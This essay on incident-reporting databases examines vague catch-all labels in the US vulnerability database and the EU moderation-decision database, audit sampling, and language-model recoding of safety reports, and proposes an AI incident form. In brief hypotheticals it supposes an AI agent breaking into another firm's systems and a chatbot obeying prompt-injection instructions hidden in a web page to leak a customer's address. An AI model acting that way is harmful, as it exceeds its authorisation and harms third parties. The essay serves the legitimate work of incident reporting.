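Even if an authority can't change a company's motives, it can change the reporting form by requiring an answer in every field or banning headings that are too vague. The operators of two large public databases have tried these methods. A 2019 ban in the US National Vulnerability Database ended new uses of some vague labels but left nearly all the old ones uncorrected. Platforms fill in the required fields in the EU's database of content moderation decisions, but some enter the same sentence in millions of records.

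### How a software flaw gets a cause label

A publicly known security flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the nonprofit MITRE created. An approved organization, usually the maker of the affected product, submits the entry. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, can then add details such as a severity score and the cause.

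The causes come from another MITRE list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases* (Şimşek, Xia and colleagues) describes it as a hierarchy of more than 940 weaknesses that become more specific toward the bottom. The level of detail matters because different causes need different repairs. "Credential Management Errors", for example, covers programs that store passwords as plain text, accept weak passwords, or have a fixed password written into their code.

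NVD's analysts choose from 130 of the weaknesses on the list, a selection that dates from 2016 and was last updated in 2019. They enter "Other" if the cause isn't among the 130, and "noinfo" (no information) if the available information doesn't reveal the cause. Medical coders make roughly the same distinction between "other specified" and "unspecified". Şimşek and colleagues counted the labels on more than 280,000 entries in December 2024.

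| Cause label | Share of entries | What a reader learns about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | Nothing |
| "Other" | 10.8% | It isn't on the short list |
| "No information" | 10.0% | The analyst couldn't identify it |
| Prohibited or discouraged | 16.2% | Its general area |
| Valid | About 45% | A reasonably specific weakness |

A residual share based only on "other" and "no information" would be 20.8%, although 55% of entries have no adequate label.

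Şimşek and colleagues write that entries marked "other" or "no information" certainly have a good match on the full list. This is plausible for "other" but seems too strong for "no information", since a longer list can't supply facts that a company never announced.

### What the 2019 ban achieved

In 2019 MITRE began marking some labels as "prohibited" or "discouraged". The prohibited ones are mostly categories, such as "Credential Management Errors", that group weaknesses without being weaknesses themselves. The discouraged ones are real weaknesses but too general to explain much.

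The ban worked for new entries, since analysts stopped using banned labels after 2019. The milder warning worked less well, since about 5% of the flaws submitted since then still have a discouraged label. Neither result shows that the new entries are more specific, because an analyst who can't use a banned label may choose "no information" instead.

The ban led to few corrections of old entries. Of the 10,026 entries with a prohibited label in August 2021, only 502 (5%) had a valid one by December 2024. The paper incorrectly gives this share as 2%. At about 150 corrections a year, fixing the rest would take more than 60 years.

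The corrections analysts did make could be useful. They changed the label of one 2013 flaw from "Numeric Errors" to "Integer Overflow or Wraparound", which means a number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it. When analysts replaced a label with a valid one, the new label was in the same branch of the hierarchy as the old one more than 90% of the time, which suggests the old labels were usually too broad, not completely wrong.

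But many changes didn't lead to a valid label. Between 2018 and 2022, 38% of label changes were to "no information". By December 2024, analysts had replaced 1,591 discouraged labels, 877 of them (55%) with another invalid label. One of these entries concerned a flaw in Firefox that could give web content privileges it shouldn't have. Its label changed from "Improper Privilege Management" to "Incorrect Comparison", which is also discouraged and seems to fit the description less well. Şimşek and colleagues suggest "Privilege Dropping / Lowering Errors".

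Changing a label to "no information" corrects false precision if the old label was a guess, but it loses information if the analyst knew the general area of the problem and deleted it because the label was no longer acceptable. The counts don't distinguish these cases.

Some banned categories also had no obvious replacement. "Permissions, Privileges, and Access Controls" is a prohibited category with no members, so an analyst who looks it up finds no list of better choices. For about 7% of the 502 corrected entries, the old category had no members among NVD's 130 labels. A ban is easier to follow if the scheme supplies replacement categories with it.

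Recording more specific causes may affect which flaws people fix first. In 328 entries that already had a severity score, analysts changed both the cause and the score. The score fell in 250 of these and rose in 69. Analysts may have learned from the cause that many flaws were less dangerous than they first seemed, but they could also have changed both fields in the same review for other reasons.

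### Blank labels and a backlog

NVD's analysis of new flaws slowed sharply in February 2024. Şimşek and colleagues report that NVD had analyzed fewer than half of the more than 30,000 flaws reported in 2024 and early 2025. Risk Based Prioritization's *CWE Counts*, a practitioner's analysis of the same data, finds that the "other" and "no information" labels had become much less common in recent years, while entries with no label rose sharply in 2024.

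A growing share of the database's entries listed no cause, so tracking only the two placeholders might give the false impression that the database had become more specific. Many of the blank entries were probably for flaws that nobody had looked at yet, so more staff could fill them in without any change to the labels.

In 2026 NIST stopped trying to add details to every entry in its vulnerability database. It now prioritizes flaws that attackers have already exploited and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. Lower-priority flaws are still listed, and the submitting organization may have supplied a cause, but NIST may never assign one itself.

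This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but the flaws that NIST labels are no longer representative of all flaws. If attackers prefer certain weaknesses, those weaknesses will be more common among the labeled entries than they are overall. Marking each blank as "not a priority", "waiting for analysis" or "cause not found" would at least show why the label is missing.

### Europe's record of moderation decisions

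The EU's Digital Services Act regulates content moderation, the removal or restriction of what users post or sell. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, services that host content must give users clear and specific reasons whenever they restrict it. Online platforms must also send these "statements of reasons" to a public database, which opened in September 2023. ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, explains in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) that the records should let regulators and researchers measure how platforms moderate.

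The database leaves out the restricted content to protect users' privacy, so a researcher can't look at a removed post and decide whether the stated reason makes sense. The fields in the record are therefore the main evidence of what happened.

In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million records from ten days in November 2023 and checked which of the form's 33 fields a platform had to complete.

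| Rule for the field | Number of fields |
|---|---|
| Always required | 8 |
| Required in certain cases | 11 |
| Optional | 8 |
| Instructions unclear | 6 |

Platforms often skipped the optional fields. The field for a link to the law or rule behind the decision was empty 99.9% of the time. About half of the records listed the language of the content, and all of those came from Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analyzed 439 million records from social media platforms and noted that the law doesn't require platforms to report the language. Researchers therefore can't use the database to compare how platforms treat posts in widely spoken languages with how they treat posts in languages that automated moderation tools handle poorly.

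### Required fields with standard answers

Making a field mandatory does not by itself make reports more specific. The form has only one free-text field that is always required, for the facts and circumstances behind the decision. Kaushal and colleagues found that large platforms filled it mostly with standard text.

| Platform | Entry in the required explanation |
|---|---|
| Google Shopping | The same general description of its review process in 99.5% of records |
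| TikTok | One sentence about its own investigations in 98.5% of records |
| Facebook and Instagram | Two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, both about violating the terms of use |

Google Shopping supplied more than half of the records, so its standard text appeared about 68 million times in ten days. A check for missing values would find nothing wrong, but a field that always contains the same sentence has zero entropy, so it can't help readers tell one decision from another.

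Google Shopping gave more specific reasons in a separate field for the rule the user had broken. For example, "Promotional overlay on image" accounted for 37% of its entries. The company left this detail out of the general explanation, so an auditor who read only that explanation would underestimate how much the company had disclosed.

Other platforms were vague in both fields. Facebook always described the broken rule as a violation of "sections 3.2" of its terms of service. When it marked content as illegal, it entered the same reference in the field for the legal basis. AliExpress, by contrast, gave individual explanations for 173,292 decisions about illegal content. In one, it explained that a product closely resembled another company's logo. Platforms can therefore give detailed answers in large numbers, at least for some kinds of decision.

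### What "99.8% terms of service" means

In one required field, platforms state whether the content was illegal or broke their own rules. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms chose the second option in 99.8% of records.

The 99.8% comes from a different field from the one for the type of violation, and a platform can cite its own terms while also choosing a specific type, such as hate speech. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, therefore misread the figure as the share of records with a catch-all violation type.

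The answer can still hide that content was illegal, because content can break both the law and a platform's rules. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report such content under their own rules. The form has a field for marking that the content was also illegal, but in a later study of eight large social media platforms, only Snapchat used this field systematically. It marked 28.9% of the decisions it had based on its own rules as also involving illegal content. The share may be very different on other platforms, but "terms of service" can cover a substantial amount of illegal content.

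### "Scope of platform service"

Every record also needs a category for the violation. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) studied all 353 million records that the eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The most common category on five of the eight was "scope of platform service", a broad heading for content that doesn't belong on the platform. Platforms could add optional keywords to narrow it down, but they seldom did. About 83% of YouTube's records had only the keyword "other".

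The lack of detail left a spike in YouTube's reports unexplained. YouTube reported about 113,000 decisions on a typical day, but 732,400 for October 5, 2023. Almost all of those concerned advertisements that it had disabled as outside the platform's scope. YouTube marked the decisions as made without automation, which is hard to believe at that volume. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell from the records whether YouTube had changed a rule, removed a large advertiser or made a reporting error.

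Vague records also make it hard to judge how platforms respond to a major event. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections and found no meaningful change in moderation. Platforms may have done nothing special for the elections, or made changes that the database's fields couldn't show. The paper also found that the problems from the database's first months persisted a year later.

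The list of categories may itself encourage vague answers. Ranucci and colleagues describe the current version, which has 14 specific headings and three catch-all ones. One catch-all, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", has keywords for nudity, age restrictions and goods the platform doesn't allow. These overlap with the specific headings for protecting minors and for unsafe or prohibited products. Any breach of a platform's rules also violates its terms, so a platform can often correctly choose either a specific heading or a general one.

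The specific headings also describe harms, but many platform rules concern other things. If a marketplace suspends a seller for failing an identity check, no harm heading clearly fits, so requiring the marketplace to choose one would only produce a wrong answer.

Ranucci and colleagues tested the list by having a language model match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the categories. The model had no legal risk to avoid, but "Other violation" was still its most common match, at 21.4% of 6,225. This is weak evidence, because the one person who checked a sample often disagreed with the model's labels and accepted only 12% of the "Other violation" ones. The overlap between the headings is stronger evidence because anyone can see it in the published list.

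### What changed after July 2025

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use common templates for their periodic transparency reports, which give moderation totals. The European Commission also adjusted the database's categories to match the templates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million records from the same eight platforms, covering the first six months under the new rules.

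The main improvement was in structure. Programs can now compare the periodic reports with the database, although the researchers still had to correct many formatting errors. The comparison showed that YouTube's report counted about 30 million decisions it had made about users' content under its own rules and on its own initiative, but the database contained only about 170,000. X, formerly Twitter, reported nearly 21 million such decisions and submitted no records of them.

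Generic answers remained common in the field for the type of content.

| Platform | Content type "other" | Text beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | More than 75% of records | "Accounts" |
| Pinterest | All records | "Pin" in 99.7% |
| TikTok | 8% of records | Inconsistent descriptions |

Based on the platforms' totals, Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest alone account for at least 347 million "other" answers, or 55% of all the records in the study. These answers have different causes. Facebook and Instagram use "other" for actions against accounts because the list has no heading for accounts. Adding one would give a specific type to at least 178 million records. "Pin" is Pinterest's word for a post, which may be an image or a video. The list already has headings for both, so Pinterest needs to use those.

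Platforms can all answer the required question about automation and still mean different things by their answers. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports, yet they marked none of their database records as fully automated. They may count a decision as only partly automated if people check the system's accuracy from time to time. For this reason, Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions.

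X's records show that a specific answer can be less credible than "other". X labeled almost all of its roughly 218,000 records "synthetic media", meaning artificially generated or altered content, and marked practically all of them as decided by people, without automation, on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. X had filed similar records in 2023, even though its own report at the time described many other kinds of violation. X's residual share for content type would be close to zero, but a researcher who trusted the field would conclude that synthetic media made up nearly all of X's moderation.

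### Experiments on forced answers

The two databases show what happened after rules changed, but neither had a comparison group. Survey researchers can test the effect more directly by giving different people different versions of a question.

People who are pressed to answer may give an opinion about something they know nothing about. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer didn't offer a way to decline. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. In an incident database, such answers would look like ordinary specific reports.

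Other experiments suggest that a "no opinion" option can also hide real answers. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reported nine experiments from three household surveys. People chose the option more often late in the interview and when they put little effort into answering. Removing it didn't make the measured opinions less consistent over time. Some people apparently used "no opinion" to avoid thinking about the question.

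These results conflict less than they seem to. People can form an opinion about a familiar subject when pressed, but they can't know anything about a law that doesn't exist. Many questions in an incident report are closer to the second case. For example, an engineer who has no record of why an AI agent deleted a file can't work out the reason by thinking harder.

Online surveys can also require an answer before a person can continue. In *Forced-Response in Online Surveys* (2007), Stieger, Reips and Voracek found that this made more people abandon the survey. A member of the public reporting an AI incident could likewise give up. A company that is legally required to report incidents can't do that, but forced answers may give it more reason to decide that a doubtful event doesn't meet the definition of an incident. No experiment appears to have tested forced answers on AI incident forms, so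 these findings are only an indirect guide.

### When compulsion adds detail

The usefulness of a required field depends first on whether the reporter knows the answer. Suppose 100 companies report an AI incident, and 60 know the cause. If the field is optional, perhaps only half of them fill it in. The table compares this with two kinds of required field. The comparison assumes that companies that know the cause report it honestly when they have to, and that the others guess among four equally likely headings if they can't choose "unknown".

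| Cause field | Correct causes | Blank or "unknown" | Wrong causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Required, with "unknown" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Required, without "unknown" | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The last version has the most correct answers and no residual share, but a reader can't tell which 30 of the 100 causes are wrong. With "unknown" available, the form collects the 60 known causes without adding errors. But companies may choose "unknown" to hide a cause they know. Medicare's check on unspecified codes partly deals with this by requiring a reason for the vague answer.

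Mandatory fields are most promising for facts that a company nearly always has, such as whether it acted against an account or a post. The list of options also needs a category for each common answer.

Banning a vague heading can likewise improve reports if the reporter has enough detail to choose a narrower heading and the list offers one. Otherwise the reporter is likely to choose "no information" or another broad heading, or to guess. Old reports also keep the vague heading unless someone has the time and the duty to correct them.

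Free text is the hardest part to enforce. A program can reject an empty box, but it would accept Facebook's two sentences every time. A regulator could count how many different explanations each company submits and read a sample of those that repeat. Repeated text isn't always evasive, since a platform may remove thousands of copies of the same advertisement for the same reason. The reviewer would need to see some of the underlying cases to judge whether it is.

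## Can auditing and recoding recover the lost detail?

Reports filed under a vague category often include a narrative that contains the missing detail. Tesla filed its trailer hitch crash under "Other", but readers of the narrative can see what the car hit. To recover such details, an analyst can read a random sample of narratives, have a program classify all of them, or infer the missing category from other records linked to the report.

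| Method | What it needs | What it recovers | Main errors it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample | Informative narratives and trained reviewers | Totals for common types | Chance and reviewers' mistakes |
| Classification by a program | Informative narratives, clear definitions and human-coded reports for testing | A category for every report | The same mistake across many reports |
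| Inference from linked records | Reliable links and many correctly labeled records | A probable category | A pull toward common patterns, and missing links |

By the data processing inequality, none of these methods can restore a fact that is in neither the report nor the linked records.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a database has 10,000 reports, 3,000 of them under "other", and its managers want to know how many of the 3,000 are serious. They could run an audit as follows:

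1. Define "serious" before anyone reads a report.
2. Draw 300 of the 3,000 reports at random.
3. Have two people read each one separately and then settle their disagreements.
4. Apply the share of serious reports in the sample to all 3,000.

If the reviewers find 60 serious reports, the share p is 20% and the estimate is 600. To see how far chance could have moved this figure, the managers calculate the standard error, where n is the size of the sample and N the number of reports under "other":

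SE = √[p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)]

This gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 15.7% to 24.3%, or about 470 to 730 serious reports. Before the audit, the number could have been anything from 0 to 3,000. Reading 1,200 reports instead of 300 would narrow the interval to roughly 550 to 650 if the share stayed at 20%.

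The audit finds only 60 of the serious reports, so about 540 remain among the 2,700 that nobody read. It also doesn't cover the 7,000 reports with specific headings. Those need a separate sample, because serious events can be misfiled there too, as when device makers filed patient deaths as malfunctions.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare events. If a new type of failure occurs five times in the 3,000 reports, each case has a 90% chance of being left out of a sample of 300, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the sample includes only one, the managers would estimate ten cases, twice the real number. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 1,350 reports. If they found none in the first 300, there could still be as many as 28 in the full set, at the same level of confidence.

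The confidence interval also assumes that reviewers judge every report correctly. In *Applying machine learning and natural language processing to patient safety event reports* (Tabaie, Tran and colleagues, 2026), one person checked 7,467 hospital reports for missed or delayed diagnoses of heart problems, with clinicians' help on unclear cases, and found 1,249. A second reviewer read a random 75 of the reports without seeing the labels. This reviewer agreed with all ten positive labels but found two more cases among the other 65.

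If the second reviewer was right, the first missed about 190 cases, but the check was so small that the number could be anywhere from about 20 to 660. One of the two extra cases the second reviewer found concerned breathing machines of mismatched sizes, and it is debatable whether that counts as a diagnostic error.

### Programs that classify hospital reports

A program can classify all 3,000 narratives instead of 300. People first write definitions and code some reports by hand. They use some of the coded reports to train the program, or to improve the prompt (the written instructions) for a language model, and keep the rest for testing. They then compare the program's answers on the test reports with their own and decide whether it is accurate enough to use on the remaining reports.

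Earlier programs had trouble with overlapping headings. In *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) started with 861 maternity-unit reports classified into 25 event types. They kept only the seven most common types, which excluded 27% of the reports, including all those of the rarest types. The best program correctly classified 75.4% of 126 test reports. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.96 out of 1 for laboratory tests. The score was only 0.40 for errors in assessment, diagnosis and monitoring, which the program often labeled as poor coordination.

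A report's wording also affects how well a language model can predict its text. *Does one size fit all?* (Fong, Adams and colleagues, 2024) compared four small language models on sentences from 47,243 hospital reports. Models trained on medical text tended to predict clinical language better, while a general model was better at predicting everyday language about communication. The study did not test how accurately the models classified reports.

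More recent language models do better on broad questions than on fine distinctions. Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026), in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 200 reports from Swedish health care. In 96% of cases, the model agreed with pharmacists on whether the report described a medication error, but it agreed on the kind of error, such as prescription, dispensing or administration, in only 76.5%. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 200 reports described medication errors. If nearly all of them did, a program that always answered "yes" would also score well.

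The prompt made a large difference. In an early version, Krifors and colleagues gave the model examples that more than 500 hospital staff had classified inconsistently, and it reached only about 50% agreement. Written rules raised this to about 75%. The final version also included pharmacists' previously unwritten rules of thumb and a second prompt that criticized each answer.

The system produces six answers for each report. Krifors and colleagues suggest accepting a category if at least five of them agree and sending the report to a person if the split is 4–2 or 3–3. This can catch ambiguous reports, but not those where the model makes the same mistake six times.

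Some programs rank reports instead of classifying them, which can be more useful for finding rare events. In *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation*, Chen, Islam and colleagues (2026) used 101,239 Canadian hospital reports to train and test a language model that puts the most severe narratives first. A committee had judged 1,037 of the reports (1%) to be highly severe. In a test on a fifth of the reports, the model's top 200 included 77% of the severe events, compared with 21% when reports were ranked by the reporters' own severity ratings. In a separate test on committee-reviewed reports, a model trained on older reports still worked well on the most recent ones.

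The weakness of the Canadian study is that the committee never reviewed about 98,600 of the reports. Safety specialists had screened them out, and the study assumed that none was highly severe. If the specialists had overlooked a severe event, the model would be trained on their mistake, and the test would penalize the model for ranking that event highly.

Overall accuracy can also conceal many missed cases. Tabaie and colleagues' best program was correct on 92.9% of test reports, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 84%. Theirs missed about a third of the heart-related diagnostic errors. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

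estimated true cases = cases flagged × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged reports that are real cases (86.6% here), and recall is the share of real cases that the program flags (64.2%). If the program flags 100 reports, about 87 are real, and dividing by recall gives an estimated total of about 135 real cases. This correction fails if the program performs differently on new data.

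### Recoding reports on AI-enabled devices

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested recoding on FDA reports about AI-enabled medical devices. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the narratives of 1,841 reports and the FDA's coding instructions, but not the manufacturers' codes. The model's event type differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports (6.5%). Its device problem code, chosen from 487 possible codes, differed much more often.

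Four people then reviewed a sample of about 90 reports where the model disagreed with the original filing. Leaving out ties, they preferred the model's event type 88% of the time and its device problem code 74% of the time. All four agreed with the model that one report filed as an injury should have been filed as a death. In that case, a stroke patient who couldn't understand instructions had vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and the equipment made it hard for staff to see the patient's distress. All four also agreed that three reports filed as deaths should have been filed as malfunctions.

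The reviewers saw only cases where the model and the manufacturer disagreed, so these percentages aren't accuracy rates. If both had chosen the same wrong code, the review would have missed the error.

Recoding also relies on the report's narrative, which may not fully describe the event. For one ultrasound system, manufacturers had often used the code "poor quality image", while the model tended to choose "defective component". Some of the narratives mentioned a faulty probe but not its effect on the image. Replacing the original code in those cases would remove the information that the images were poor, so it is safer to store both codes.

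### Language models in AI incident databases

Mylius explains that the MIT tracker, which classifies the AI Incident Database's contents, uses its language model twice for each incident. The model first summarizes the news reports, lists the harms and assigns the risk categories. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

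The MIT AI Risk Initiative later compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. When classifying risk level under the EU AI Act, four models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. The team used one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to study the errors and suggest clarifications to the prompt. With the clarified prompt, Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts at least as closely as they agreed with each other on all five taxonomies.

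This result is encouraging but weak. The team improved the prompt using the same ten incidents it used for the final scores, so the prompt may work less well on other incidents. The comparison also favors the models, because they only had to match the answers the experts agreed on after discussion, while the human baseline measures how often the experts agreed before discussion.

The *incident timeline* page of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker says the tool agrees with experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The two experts in the pilot had a kappa of only 0.31 for severity, so a tool could match that level of agreement and still be unreliable.

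*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different test, using entries from the AI Incident Database. People and a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each incident matched a precise question about either injuries from self-driving vehicles or harm from AI chatbots. The model could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate". The table shows the average agreement (kappa) between pairs of people and between the model and a person.

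| Question | Two people | Model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving: right kind of victim or setting? | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving: right kind of harm? | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving: full match? | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: right kind of victim or setting? | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: right kind of harm? | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: full match? | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did as well as people on the overall decision but much worse at identifying the kind of harm in self-driving incidents. Each topic had only three or four human raters, and the model ran once, so small differences in the table mean little. Mengesha and colleagues disregard one perfect agreement score between the model and a human rater because that rater may have seen the model's labels.

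In two studies with narrower questions, language models did somewhat worse than human coders. For *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo labeled what people did to repair the harm in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On 200 incidents that people had also coded, it was right on 87% of the actions and 79% of the people or organizations involved, while the human coders' reliability was 93% and 90%. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 between two researchers and 0.76 between a language model and their agreed answers. The researchers then tightened the prompt and used the model on all 286 incidents.

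Language models may also avoid "other" when it is the right answer. In *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*, GPT-4 used "other" headings less often than clinicians who coded the same terms. Some of its labels could therefore be more specific than the terms justified.

### Inferring a category from linked records

Linked records can help when the narrative is poor. The most useful are other records of the same event, such as a server log or a patient's file, because they can add facts about what happened. Linking requires an identifier that appears in both records. Tabaie and colleagues used patients' record numbers and birth dates to match safety reports to health records, but could match only 77% of the reports with usable narratives. They left out the other 2,248, which may have differed from the matched reports.

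A program can also infer a category from records of similar events. Şimşek and colleagues built one called FixV2W to replace invalid cause labels in the National Vulnerability Database. It doesn't read the descriptions of software flaws. It uses a knowledge graph, a network in which flaws, affected products and causes are points and the known relationships between them are links. It works roughly as follows:

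1. The researchers build the graph from the database as it stood in August 2021.
2. A model turns each point and each type of link into a list of numbers. It adjusts the numbers until real links score higher than invented ones.
3. For a flaw with an invalid label, the program lists the more specific causes under that label that are also among the 130 causes the database's analysts use.
4. It scores a link between the flaw and each candidate, then ranks the candidates.

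Şimşek and colleagues tested FixV2W on flaws that analysts had relabeled by December 2024, replacing invalid labels with valid ones. They checked whether the program's labels matched the analysts'.

| | Prohibited labels | Discouraged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 502 | 715 |
| Correct label in the top ten | 65% | About 17% |
| Correct label or one in the same branch | 93% | 52% |
| No candidates to choose from | 7% | About 48% |

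Much of the difference comes from the list of 130. Nearly every prohibited label tested had at least one more-specific cause on the list, but nearly half of the discouraged labels had none. For those labels, the program had nothing to rank, which counted as a failure.

Şimşek and colleagues report that, without those cases, the correct label was in the top ten for 38% of discouraged labels, or 34% using another total in the same paper. The same adjustment raises the figure for prohibited labels from 65% to 70%, so the missing candidates don't explain the whole gap between the two kinds of label. Some correct labels may not have been candidates because they weren't directly below the old label in the hierarchy. Şimşek and colleagues suggest searching all 130 causes when there are no candidates.

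Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. Finding a label in the right branch is fairly easy because the candidates come from the same part of the hierarchy as the old label, and analysts' corrections usually stay there too. Ranking the correct label in the top ten isn't difficult either when there are few candidates. A more informative result is that the program ranked the correct label first for 52% of prohibited labels.

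The test also covers only the 5% or so of prohibited labels that analysts chose to correct. If they corrected the easiest cases, FixV2W may do worse on the rest. The test treats the analysts' corrections as right, though some may be wrong.

A similar program for AI incidents could use links to the developer, the model and the tools involved. It would have far fewer records to learn from, and it would tend to assign the usual cause to a familiar product even when the kind of failure was new. As with the redistribution of vague death codes, it would infer a probable cause from other cases, which is not a finding about the incident itself. Its results would be most useful as suggestions for a person to check.

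### Should reporters write only a narrative?

If software can classify narratives, perhaps reporters should only describe what happened, in their own words, and let the software assign all the categories.

There is good evidence that reporters classify poorly. In Chen and colleagues' Canadian study, severe events were far more common near the top of the list when a program ranked the narratives than when the ranking used reporters' own ratings. Reviewers of the FDA reports usually preferred the model's codes to the manufacturers'. A narrative-only form would also save time and prevent reporters from choosing a mild-sounding heading.

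The approach would also help when a taxonomy becomes outdated. If the database adds a heading for file deletions, a program can apply it to every old narrative in a few hours, so the new heading doesn't create a false trend. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, includes its coding instructions as a prompt that other researchers can run with any model. Every label needs an exact supporting quotation from the source, which makes errors easier to find. Most of the tests described above used models from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

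The main problem is missing facts. Tabaie and colleagues started with 12,466 hospital reports and discarded 22.1% because the description was empty or insufficient. One of the discarded descriptions recorded that a fluid had leaked into a patient's arm, and little else. No program could work out from it whether anyone had made a diagnostic error. A question about the diagnosis on the form might have prompted the reporter to provide that information. Similarly, an engineer who describes how an AI agent deleted some files may not think to mention the model version.

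Software could ask follow-up questions while the person writes the report. This might work well, but the form would again contain specific questions, even if a program chose them.

Companies can also write narratives that reveal very little. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's systems, and the company reports, "During testing, an automated process interacted with an external environment outside its intended configuration." A program might reasonably classify this as a configuration error. If the form included a yes-or-no question about unauthorized access, the company would have to admit the break-in, give a false answer or visibly avoid it.

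The EU's database of moderation decisions provides some evidence of this problem. A program that relied only on Google Shopping's standard explanations would have put nearly all of the company's decisions in one category, although the company named the specific rule in a separate field. None of the hospital or AI incident studies above tested a language model on text that lawyers had written to limit a company's liability.

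A model's errors are also more likely than reporters' errors to fall under the same heading. If people misfile 100 of 1,000 file deletions across 20 other headings, each heading gains about five reports, a barely noticeable increase. If a program files all 100 under "access control failure", the increase could look like a new problem. Lambros and Wilson found that one classifier put too many incidents in a few crowded categories. They also describe deepfake videos that fit three of their headings equally well, so the counts depend on which heading the classifier tends to assign.

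Repeating the classification doesn't solve this, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In the MIT pilot, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time when it ran three times on the same incident, and the least consistent model did so 69% of the time. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. But a consistent error is easier to correct once an audit finds it, because the database's maintainers can change the prompt and recode every affected report.

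Changing the model can create a false trend even when the new model is better. If 1,000 relevant incidents happen every year, and the old model finds 64% of them while its replacement finds 90%, the count rises from 640 to 900, an increase of about 41%.

Changing the prompt may have a similar effect. The Swedish researchers found large differences between prompts. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study of how people responded to AI failures, found that different prompts gave almost the same distribution of labels, but a distribution can stay the same when individual reports change labels in ways that cancel out.

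The MIT tracker plans to reclassify the whole AI Incident Database with an updated model and prompt, which would keep old and new incidents comparable. The OECD monitor, which uses OpenAI's o3-mini, would need to do the same if it changed models. Recoding is possible only if a database has kept the original narratives. It should also keep the old labels and record which model and prompt produced them, because the earlier results may be impossible to reproduce once a company retires the model.

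## How should an AI incident report and database be built?

Software can classify a detailed narrative but can't add facts that nobody wrote down, so an AI incident scheme needs both a narrative and specific questions. The design proposed here takes most of its parts from medicine, aviation and device safety, and each part has one of three labels. "Tested elsewhere" means researchers have measured the part's effect in another field, sometimes with a weak comparison. "Inferred" means related evidence supports it. "Untested" means only an argument supports it so far.

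| Part of the form | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for event, harm, cause, system and evidence | Inferred | Device makers filed deaths under "malfunction" in a field that mixed outcome with cause |
| Four kinds of non-answer | Tested elsewhere | Recorded reasons for missing HIV data narrowed the range of possible results |
| An explanation for each non-answer | Untested | Medicare requires one, apparently without a published study of the effect |
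| Prompts for more detail | Tested elsewhere | Norway's electronic death certificates had fewer vague entries, mostly of the mildest kinds |
| A short first report and a fuller later one | Inferred | Device makers replace temporary codes as they investigate |
| Logs and system details | Untested | A published proposal with one worked example |

### Five questions and four non-answers

The report begins with a narrative, followed by separate questions about what happened, what harm resulted, why it happened, which system was involved and what evidence supports the answers. A single "type of incident" field would make reporters choose among these facts. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page (a "prompt injection"), and a chatbot that reads the page follows them and leaks a customer's address. "Privacy leak" describes the harm, "prompt injection" the cause and "chatbot" the system.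 All three labels are correct, but the reporter could record only one.

A reporter who can't choose a heading gives one of four other answers and explains it.

| Answer | Meaning | Required explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Not on this list | The reporter knows the fact, but no heading fits | The fact itself, in a sentence |
| Not known yet | The reporter doesn't have the fact | What they have checked and who else might know |
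| Withheld | The reporter knows the fact but won't make it public | The reason, and who has the full answer |
| Does not apply | The question makes no sense for this event | Why |

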